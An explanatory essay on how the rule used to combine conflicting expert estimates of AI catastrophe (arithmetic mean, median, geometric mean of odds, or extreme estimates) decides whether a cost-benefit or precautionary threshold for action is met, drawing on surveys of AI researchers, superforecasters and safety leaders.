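# How the rule for combining conflicting estimates of AI catastrophe decides whether a threshold for action is met

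## What is a threshold for action, and why does disagreement make it hard to apply?

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its own future. Others put the chance close to zero. A government considering a licensing law and a company deciding whether to release a new system both have to take these conflicting views into account. One common proposal is to act if the probability of catastrophe exceeds a fixed level, called a threshold. Applying the threshold requires a single probability, but experts give many different ones. Whether the threshold is met can therefore depend on how the decision-maker combines their estimates.

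### What a percentage for catastrophe means

The probability of an AI catastrophe is subjective. It measures someone's confidence and isn't calculated from past cases. Someone who says 10% is as confident of catastrophe as they would be of drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. Philosophers call this degree of confidence a credence, and people who discuss AI risk call their credence in an AI catastrophe p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom) as the subjective probability that AI will cause an existentially catastrophic outcome. "Doom" usually covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. By convention, people state their p(doom) as a single percentage, but there is no standard method for estimating it.

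*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates such a percentage from the answers to four questions. Will AI that can do every economically valuable task arrive within the period? If it arrives, will it take over the key decisions? If it takes over, will its goals conflict with human flourishing? And if its goals are good at first, will it fail to correct them when they later turn out to be wrong? Answering 50% to all four gives a p(doom) of about 19%. Answering 20% to the first and 10% to each of the others gives 0.38%. Neither set of answers looks unreasonable, but the results differ by a factor of about fifty.

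Real estimates lie further apart than that. Growiec and Prettner list figures from under 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to over 95%, for the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Some of the spread may come from people answering different questions. They may have different periods in mind, such as the next decade or the whole century, and only some may assume that superintelligent AI gets built. Averaging the answers of a panel (the people whose estimates someone wants to combine) makes sense only if its members all answered the same question.

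Some sceptics reject any attempt to put a probability on AI catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes the argument that a valid probability requires prior occurrences and a known mechanism. AI doom has no prior occurrences, and on this view its mechanism is unknown too, so any number for it is speculation. That is a fair warning against reading a p(doom) as if it were an accident rate, but a government must still decide whether to act. If it declines because no valid probability exists, it does the same thing it would have done with a very low estimate.

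### The break-even formula

A threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which a given measure is worth taking. The simplest way to find one is to compare what the measure costs with the loss it prevents on average. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the measure, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. The measure removes a share r of that, so its expected benefit is prL, and this exceeds the cost when

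p > C/(rL).

Suppose a measure costs 1 and halves the risk of a loss of 200, measured in the same unit. Its threshold is 1/(0.5 × 200), or 1%. If the true probability of the loss is 3%, the measure prevents an expected loss of 3, three times its cost. If the probability is 0.5%, it prevents an expected loss of 0.5 and isn't worth its cost. A measure that costs the same but removes only a quarter of the risk has a threshold of 2%.

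Meteorology has had a version of this rule since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives it for measures that give full protection (r = 1), so that the threshold is C/L, and collects ratios from real businesses. The ratio is 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. If each user faces a 5% chance of damaging weather, the raisin grower should protect the crop and the road authority should not grit the road, because their costs and potential losses differ.

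Two of Richardson's assumptions are much harder to accept for AI. One is that the forecasts are reliable, meaning that the event follows on about 5% of the occasions when the forecast is 5%. Weather forecasters can check this against thousands of days and correct any bias, but nobody can check a p(doom) that way. The other is that users care only about their average expense over many occasions, but extinction could happen only once.

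Terrorism is a closer comparison, because attacks are rare and the probabilities rest heavily on judgment. Mueller and Stewart, in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use the same four quantities as the formula above, including how much a security measure reduces the risk. In Slate, they give the example of a dangerous curve on a road, where warning signs reduce risk by making an accident less likely and a crash barrier reduces it by making an accident less harmful. They also use what they call break-even analysis, in which the analyst calculates how often attacks would have to happen to justify the expense. This lets the analyst find a threshold without first settling the argument about p.

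The loss from an AI catastrophe is so large that the formula can produce very low thresholds. The economist Charles Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which implies a loss of $10 million for each death. A programme that cost $1,000 per person and halved the risk would then have a threshold of 0.02%. If the same programme removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 1%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on r, the share of the risk removed, and there is no record of averted AI catastrophes from which to estimate it.

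### Thresholds from growth models and from precaution

The formula suits a safety measure with a price. The larger decision is whether to build a dangerous technology at all. Not building it would mean forgoing prosperity, and economists have built models to weigh that loss against the risk. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

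Their planner compares two futures. In one, humans keep control, AI poses no risk of extinction, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over. With probability p everyone dies at once, which the model values at zero; otherwise consumption grows much faster, at a rate the economists vary from 5% to 40% a year. If W₀ is the welfare of the slow, safe future and W₁ is the welfare of the fast one if everyone survives, the planner builds the AI when (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀, or when p is below 1 − W₀/W₁. Above that level, it is better not to build the AI, so the tolerable risk is a threshold in the same sense as before.

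The tolerable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is above 1, there is a limit to how good any amount of consumption can make life, so people who are already comfortable would gain little from explosive growth and could lose everything they have. At 1 or below, there is no such limit. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, which has a coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the tolerable risk is 0.28%. Across all the growth and discount rates they try, it ranges from 0.05% to 0.3% at a coefficient of 1.5, from about 0.0001% to 0.001% at a coefficient of 2, and from 5.5% to 91% at a coefficient of exactly 1.

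Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most empirical estimates fall there. They also warn that those estimates concern ordinary choices about consumption, and may be a poor guide to how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. The results also depend on a less visible assumption about present consumption, which the model measures in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. The published results correspond to a present level of roughly 47,000 times that minimum. With 50 times the minimum instead, the same equations give a baseline tolerable risk of almost 9%. It therefore seems unwise to treat the 0.28% as precise, although risk aversion clearly lowers the threshold.

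Jones (2025) reports similar results from another model in lecture slides. The acceptable one-off risk is 33% when the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, and 2% or less when it is 2 or 3. But if AI also cured enough disease to halve death rates, even the more risk-averse society would accept a 25% risk. This is because people care about their total risk of dying, which AI could lower by curing diseases such as cancer.

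A threshold can also be based on precaution, without a welfare calculation. For example, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) uses the accident rate of commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI.

These thresholds differ enormously, mostly because people value different things and disagree about what a measure would achieve. A decision-maker can in principle settle both questions before seeing any forecasts. Suppose a government has done so for the weaker measure from the earlier example, which costs 1 and removes a quarter of the risk of a loss of 200. Its threshold is therefore 2%, but it still needs a probability to compare with that threshold.

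### Odds, and a panel of two

Probabilities can be averaged on more than one natural scale. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Odds as a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.111 |
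| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.053 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.001 |

The size of a disagreement depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or in odds. Going from 0.1% to 10% and going from 50% to 59.9% are both increases of 9.9 percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 111 and the second by about 1.5. Only the odds reflect how much larger the first change is, taking someone from near-dismissal to serious worry.

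Suppose the government consults two experts it trusts equally. One puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%. To combine these estimates, the government needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns a panel's estimates into one number or one verdict. The obvious choice is the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the probabilities divided by how many there are. Here the mean is 5.05%, well above the 2% threshold, so the government acts.

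For two people, the geometric mean of odds multiplies their odds and takes the square root. Multiplying 1/9 by 1/999 gives 1/8,991, and the square root of that is about 1/95, or a probability of about 1.04%. This is well below 2%, so the government does nothing. For a cost of 1, the measure would prevent an expected loss of about 2.5 if the probability is 5.05%, but only about 0.5 if it is 1.04%. The two calculations differ only in how they average the estimates, since the experts' evidence and opinions and the government's threshold are the same in both.

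In most everyday disagreements, the choice of rule wouldn't matter. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) opens with three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be eradicated by 2030. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 50%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 49%. Choosing between those rules would affect the decision only if the threshold fell between the two results. The choice starts to matter when some estimates are many times larger than others and at least one is close to zero, as is common in panels on AI catastrophe.

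### What the combined number is for

Elkin and Pettigrew think that no single way of pooling opinions, including either of the two averages, works for every occasion, because people pool opinions for different purposes. They may want to summarise a group's views for a policymaker, to have collective estimates that are as accurate as possible, or to choose an action on the group's behalf. In debates about AI risk, one average often has to serve all of these purposes at once.

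A description of a group's views should show what its members think. Both averages describe the two experts badly, since neither expert believes anything near 5.05% or 1.04%. It is better to give the two estimates themselves or, for a larger panel, to describe the whole spread of estimates.

When the goal is prediction, the test is different: how close the combined estimate comes to what happens. Researchers can compare aggregation rules by applying them to forecasts on hundreds of questions whose answers are now known and scoring the results. They can't do this for human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. The evidence about accuracy therefore has to come from other subjects, and someone has to argue that it also applies to extinction.

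The decision depends only on whether the combined estimate falls above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 2%, the government takes the measure whether the estimate is 3% or 60%, but moving from 1.9% to 2.1% reverses the decision. Someone scoring forecasts for accuracy would treat the first difference as huge and the second as negligible. A rule with an excellent forecasting record could therefore still lead to the wrong decision if its errors fall around 2%.

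## How far apart are the estimates of AI catastrophe?

Since 2022, researchers have asked several groups of informed people how likely an AI catastrophe is. The typical answer was 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records and 25% among leaders in AI safety. A government with a threshold of 2% could therefore determine whether the threshold is met by choosing whom to ask, before choosing any rule for combining the answers. But some of the difference between the groups arises because they didn't all answer the same question.

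### What AI researchers answered

The largest set of estimates comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. All had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. A journal published the survey results two years later.

A random 1,321 of the respondents estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of power for humanity. The question set no deadline. The median, or middle answer, was 5%, and the arithmetic mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because answers can lie much further above 5% than below it. One answer of 70% pulls the mean up from 5% as much as thirteen answers of 0% pull it down, and about one respondent in twenty answered 70% or more.

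Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so the sample may over-represent people who worry about AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the organisers say that their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. They also found that the median was 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the same as in the full sample. This is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the median, but weaker evidence about the mean. People who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, and a modest surplus of high answers can raise the mean without changing the median.

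AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In October 2025 it said the results were coming soon, but it doesn't appear to have published them since. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, from November 2026, still relies on the 2023 answers. The best-known figures for expert opinion are therefore three years old, and the field has changed a great deal in that time.

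*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That figure can't be compared with a threshold, because it measures support for a policy rather than the probability of catastrophe. Each respondent who wants a slowdown has already weighed the risk against the drawbacks of slowing down, using an unknown probability and threshold.

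### The same researchers, asked differently

Grace and colleagues gave different versions of the extinction question to random groups to test how much the wording mattered. One group of 661 estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. But loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause these outcomes, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for AI advances in general.

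The change in opinion behind that doubling was small. For AI advances in general, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and for loss of control 51% did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while opinion shifts, then jump to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents answer 10% or higher. A third group of 655 answered the general question with a 100-year limit, and its median was 5%.

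Almost everyone in the survey also answered a different kind of question. Respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, down from 14% in the 2022 round. The median was 5% in both years.

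A mean can fall while the median stays the same if only the high answers drop. Suppose five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 44%, for a mean of 14%. If the last two lower their answers to 12% and 27%, the mean falls to 9% but the median is still 5%. Something like this happened between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, as the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 round covered only two of the six venues included in 2023, but researchers from those two answered much like the rest in 2023, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the fall.

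Suppose a government will act if the mean exceeds 10%. It would have acted on the 2022 answers about "extremely bad" outcomes but not on the 2023 answers. It would have acted in 2023 if it had used the general extinction question, which had a mean of 16.2%. Both 2023 means come from the same survey in the same month. Chance can't explain the difference between them, because the higher mean has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, based on 1,321 answers with a standard deviation of 23 points.

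The difference is also the opposite of what one would expect. The "extremely bad" question should have received the higher estimates, because it assumes that very capable AI will exist and the other question doesn't. The most likely explanation is the format. Dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people to leave room for the other four, while considering extinction alone does not.

For the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, and concluded that the answer was mostly not extinction. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something that seems almost certain. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 86% of respondents thought the spread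 of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### The forecasting tournament

The AI authors spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. The 169 participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, spent much longer. Some were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. Others were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate.

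According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, revised them and wrote down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons. It couldn't reward people for being right about 2100, so for distant dates it rewarded those who best predicted the other participants' forecasts.

The median probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. The experts' median is imprecise because there were so few of them. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for it, while the superforecasters' interval is 0.10% to 0.75%. A threshold of 2% is therefore well above the superforecasters' interval but well inside the experts' interval.

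Estimates within each group differed far more than the two groups' medians did. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some participants answered exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' answers lay between one in a thousand and near certainty. The spread among the very small estimates probably matters less than its size suggests, since one in a billion and one in a trillion lead to the same decision at almost any threshold. People also have little practice with such numbers. Grace and colleagues report that when the institute showed members of the public examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds, their estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than when it asked in a different way. They think AI researchers may be less affected by how the question is asked, because they are used to numbers, but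 their survey didn't test this.

The participants argued for months and had incentives to persuade each other and understand each other's thinking, but their estimates hardly converged. A decision-maker who waits for consensus may therefore still need a rule for combining the estimates.

Sceptics in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. These arguments are specifically about extinction, so someone can accept them and still expect a disaster. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians rose to 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. On this definition of catastrophe, the superforecasters' median is just above a 2% threshold.

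### Leaders in AI safety

The highest group figures come from people who work to reduce these risks. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half the answers fell between 14% and 50%. The lowest was 5%, equal to the median among AI authors, and the highest was 95%.

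The summit attendees' 25% is a poor measure of what experts in general believe. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to spend a career on it or be invited to the summit, and the organisers accepted a critic's point that the guest list favoured one circle of organisations and ideas even within AI safety. Before answering, some attendees had also read memos about which dangers deserved more attention. Their estimate could still be closer to the truth than the AI authors' 5%, because they have probably thought about the question for much longer, and some may have entered the field because the arguments convinced them.

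The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include risks such as nuclear war. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently, so the median combines estimates of different outcomes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive.

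### The public warnings of September 2026

Estimates of this kind became front-page news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next ten years above 10%. Tom's Hardware used the figure in its headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

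Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. Hinton also said anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess.

Averaging a list like this would be a mistake. Journalists quote people who are famous or hold striking views, each person chooses what "doom" means, and people who don't give a number are left out. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman called predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible,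 but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gives no probability. If sceptics are more reluctant than worried people to put a figure on something they consider speculative, an average of published figures will be too high as a summary of informed opinion.

### Different periods, assumptions and outcomes

The groups' main results look comparable until the outcome and the period stand next to them.

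| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 559 AI authors | 2022 | "Extremely bad", if human-level AI exists | Long run | 5% | 14% |
| 2,704 AI authors | 2023 | "Extremely bad", if human-level AI exists | Long run | 5% | 9% |
| 1,321 AI authors | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| 661 AI authors | 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No limit | 10% | – |
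| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% | – |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

Hubinger's figure covers ten years. The nearest equivalent from the tournament is extinction by 2030, to which the median AI expert gave a 0.02% chance and the median superforecaster 0.0001%. Hubinger's estimate is at least 500 times the experts' median and at least 100,000 times the superforecasters', although he made it four years later, with much more capable systems to judge from.

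There is no reliable way to convert an estimate for one period into an estimate for another. If the risk were the same every year, the AI experts' 3% by 2100 would imply about 0.3% by 2030. Their median for 2030 was a fifteenth of that, presumably because they expected the danger to come from systems that were still decades away. Someone who thinks such systems are only a few years away could put the risk over ten years almost as high as the risk over a century.

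Estimates also rest on different assumptions. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% in the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction from AI. For AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' median was then just over twice the superforecasters', compared with about nine times in the earlier forecasts for 2100. This suggests that much of the gap between the groups reflects disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive and how soon harm would follow.

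Some of the apparent increase may come from a change in the question. The later question was about extinction but did not name a cause, and the superforecasters' median in the tournament for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%.

Different decisions need different versions of the estimate. Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk applies to the choice of whether to build AI that takes over, so it should be compared with the probability of extinction if someone builds it. A government budgeting for protection against AI disasters needs the overall probability, which accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives.

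The definitions differ most in which outcome they cover. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons in between. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest mean was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

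A catastrophe here could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. None of these is close to extinction. The financial threshold is also much easier to meet than the one for deaths, since $100 billion corresponds to only 10,000 deaths at Jones's value of $10 million per death. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move individual risks above or below 10%. A chart of these results in Scribner's article on how AI could kill everyone correctly labels them as catastrophic harm, but a hurried reader could easily mistake 21.5% for the chance of extinction by 2030.

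A weaker definition of catastrophe calls for a higher threshold, because the measure would prevent less harm. The safety programme that costs $1,000 per person and halves the risk had a threshold of 0.02% when the loss was everyone's death. A catastrophe that kills one million of the world's roughly eight billion people is 8,000 times smaller. If everyone in the world paid for the same programme to halve that risk, the threshold would be 8,000 times higher, at 160%, which is above any possible probability. A 0.1% chance of extinction would therefore justify the programme, even though a 21.5% chance of a million deaths would not.

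## What verdict does each rule give on the same numbers?

Suppose five experts estimate the probability of the same AI catastrophe over the same period, and their estimates are 0.05%, 0.5%, 5%, 20% and 60%. This spread is much narrower than that of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Depending on the aggregation rule, the figure that a decision-maker compares with the threshold can be as low as 0.05% or as high as 60%.

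### The rules as formulas

Call the estimates p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, where n is the number of people on the panel.

The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n. The five estimates add up to 85.55%, so their mean is 17.1%. The highest estimate accounts for 12 of those percentage points, and the two lowest together account for about 0.1.

The median here is 5%. If a panel has an even number of members, the median is halfway between the two middle estimates, so for a panel of two it equals the arithmetic mean.

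The geometric mean of odds works as it did for the panel of two, but with the nth root in place of the square root. If o₁ to oₙ are the estimates expressed as odds, the pooled odds are:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The panel's odds are 1 to 1,999, 1 to 199, 1 to 19, 1 to 4 and 3 to 2. Their product is about 1 to 20.2 million, and the fifth root of that is about 1 to 28.9. That is a probability of 1/29.9, or 3.3%.

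Statisticians also call the geometric mean of odds logarithmic pooling, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that averaging log-odds may be the most natural way to think of the rule. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine language models' forecasts using a more flexible version that multiplies each forecaster's log-odds by a weight learned from past questions. If each of the n forecasters has a weight of 1/n, the result is the geometric mean of odds.

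The lowest-estimate rule compares the smallest p with the threshold, and the highest-estimate rule compares the largest. Assuming the decision-maker accepts all five of this panel's estimates as reasonable, the credible range runs from 0.05% to 60%. A decision-maker can also mix the two ends with a pessimism weight a, which gives a × highest + (1 − a) × lowest. At a = 0.5 the result is just over 30%. The result exceeds a 10% threshold when a is above about 0.17, and a 1% threshold when a is above about 0.016. None of these rules uses the three middle estimates.

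### Verdicts at five thresholds

| Rule | Figure | 0.01% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 0.05% | Act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.3% | Act | Act | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Median | 5% | Act | Act | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.1% | Act | Act | Act | Act | Don't act |
| Highest estimate | 60% | Act | Act | Act | Act | Act |

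At a threshold of 0.01%, all five rules lead to action, and at 1% all but the lowest-estimate rule do. At thresholds between 4% and 10%, the two averages and the median don't all give the same verdict. At 50%, only the highest-estimate rule leads to action.

The government with a 2% threshold would act on this panel's estimates whether it used the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. With the two experts at 10% and 0.1%, it would act if it used the arithmetic mean but not if it used the geometric mean of odds. Whether the choice of rule changes the decision depends on where the threshold lies as well as on how widely the experts disagree.

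### Why the figures usually come in this order

The median and both averages always lie between the lowest and highest estimates. Their order depends on how the estimates spread around the median and on whether one measures that spread in percentage points or in odds.

The arithmetic mean is above the median, as it was in the survey of AI researchers, because the high estimates are further from the median in percentage points than the low ones. The geometric mean of odds is below the median because the low estimates are further away when odds are compared as ratios. The middle expert's odds are about 105 times and 10.5 times those of the two people below, and these factors multiply to about 1,100. The two people above have odds 4.75 times and 28.5 times the middle expert's, which multiply to only about 135.

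Estimates of small probabilities often have this shape, because one person's odds can be any number of times smaller than the median. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a two-person example in which estimates of 0.1% and 50% combine to about 3% under logarithmic pooling. Their arithmetic mean is just over 25%.

The geometric mean of odds can be higher than the median, though, if the sceptics are less extreme. If the two lowest estimates were 1% and 2% and the other three were unchanged, the geometric mean of odds would be 7.7%, the median would still be 5%, and the arithmetic mean would be 17.6%.

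Pushing the geometric mean of odds above the arithmetic mean is much harder. It can't happen if every estimate is below 50%, because in that range each extra percentage point raises the odds by a smaller proportion than the one before. Above 50%, each extra point raises the odds by a larger proportion, so the geometric mean of odds can come out higher when some people are nearly certain of catastrophe. In this panel, the expert at 60% would have to move above about 99.9992% for that to happen.

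The arithmetic mean can also fall below the median, even when a distribution has its longer tail on the right, as estimates of AI risk do. Textbooks often teach otherwise, but von Hippel (2005) shows that their rule fails quite often when many people give the same answer, as with the number of adults in American households. This matters for surveys about AI because respondents like round numbers. If a panel answers 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 5% and 12%, the longer tail is on the right, but the mean is 4.4% and the median is 5%.

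The mean and median may barely differ when estimates centre on 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, and that the median answer was in the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so its answers are a poor guide to wider opinion, but they show that the mean and median don't always differ widely.

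### Changing one person's mind

The table shows how the imaginary panel's result changes when one member's estimate changes and the other four stay the same.

| Change | Geometric mean of odds | Median | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 5% | 17.1% |
| Lowest falls from 0.05% to 0.00005% | 0.9% | 5% | 17.1% |
| Highest rises from 60% to 99% | 7.4% | 5% | 24.9% |
| Middle falls from 5% to 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 16.2% |

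In the second row, the most sceptical expert's estimate drops from one in 2,000 to one in 2 million. The median does not change, and the arithmetic mean falls by a hundredth of a percentage point. But the geometric mean of odds drops below 1%, so a government using that rule with a 1% threshold would no longer act. The verdict changes when the sceptic's estimate falls below roughly one in a million, and few people could say with confidence whether their own estimate belongs above or below that level.

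The size of this effect depends on the share of panel members who change their estimates. Dividing one person's odds by 1,000 divides the pooled odds by the nth root of 1,000, which is about 4 for a panel of five. For the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the general extinction question, the divisor would be about 1.005, so no single sceptic could change the pooled odds much. But if a tenth of the members of a panel of any size divided their odds by 1,000, the pooled odds would halve.

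Raising the highest estimate to 99% takes the arithmetic mean past a 20% threshold, and takes the geometric mean of odds past 4% and above the median. Raising it further to 99.99%, the estimate Roman Yampolskiy has given, adds only 0.2 percentage points to the arithmetic mean but takes the geometric mean of odds from 7.4% to 16.8%. The arithmetic mean therefore barely changes when an estimate already close to 0% or 100% moves even closer, while the geometric mean of odds can change substantially.

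The median doesn't respond to either extreme, but it is vulnerable to changes in the middle estimate, which it matches exactly until that estimate passes the next one above or below it. When the middle expert goes from 5% to 0.6%, the median no longer meets a 1% threshold, but both averages still do.

Removing extreme answers before averaging is one way to limit their influence. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) did this with eleven members' estimates of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, which ran from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts, took the geometric mean of odds of the other nine, and published 25%. Including all eleven would give about 27%. The difference is small because the highest forecast raises the average by about as much as the lowest reduces it.

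Trimming the lowest and highest estimates makes more difference to the panel of five. The geometric mean of odds rises from 3.3% to 3.9%, while the arithmetic mean falls from 17.1% to 8.5%. A government that used the arithmetic mean with a 10% threshold would therefore act on the full panel but not on the trimmed one, so trimming can matter as much as the choice of average.

### Answers of 0% and 100%

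Real surveys include answers of 0% and 100%, which the geometric mean of odds can't handle. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so the product is zero and the combined probability is 0%, no matter how worried everyone else is. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and pushes the result to 100%. If a panel contains both, the rule gives no result. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that software which returns 50% in that case is following a convention, not the rule.

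This is a practical problem for the survey of AI researchers, whose answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. An analyst who wants a geometric mean of odds from such data must first replace the zeros. That may be reasonable, since many people who type 0% probably mean "too small to bother with", but the choice of replacement can decide whether a threshold is met. Suppose the most sceptical of the five experts had answered 0%. Replacing that answer with one in 10,000 gives a combined estimate of 2.4%, one in a million gives 0.99%, and one in a billion gives 0.25%. Only the first of these estimates meets a threshold of 1%.

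### The interval in which the choice matters

If one rule gives x and another gives a larger figure y, they lead to different decisions only when the threshold is at least x and below y.

Tammet and colleagues tested how this affects losses by simulating a system that had to decide whether to send a possibly faulty answer for human review. The system received two reports based on independent evidence, for which neither the arithmetic mean nor the geometric mean of odds was the correct rule. When the loss from a review was half the loss from a missed fault, both averages always led to the same decisions as the correct rule, so they did equally well. When it was a fifth, they did worse. For example, the avoidable loss per decision was 0.182 times the loss from one missed fault, against a minimum of 0.165.

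The tie at one half follows from a general result about pairs of estimates. Tammet and colleagues prove that the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds both exceed 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%. For example, with estimates of 30% and 80%, the two means give 55% and 57%. This agreement doesn't extend to larger panels. Three estimates of 1%, 80% and 80% have an arithmetic mean of 53.7%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 35%.

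For the panel of five, the two averages and the median give different verdicts only at thresholds between 3.3% and 17.1%. Adding the lowest- and highest-estimate rules to these three widens the range to between 0.05% and 60%. If the choice is only between the median and the arithmetic mean, the range is between 5% and 17.1%.

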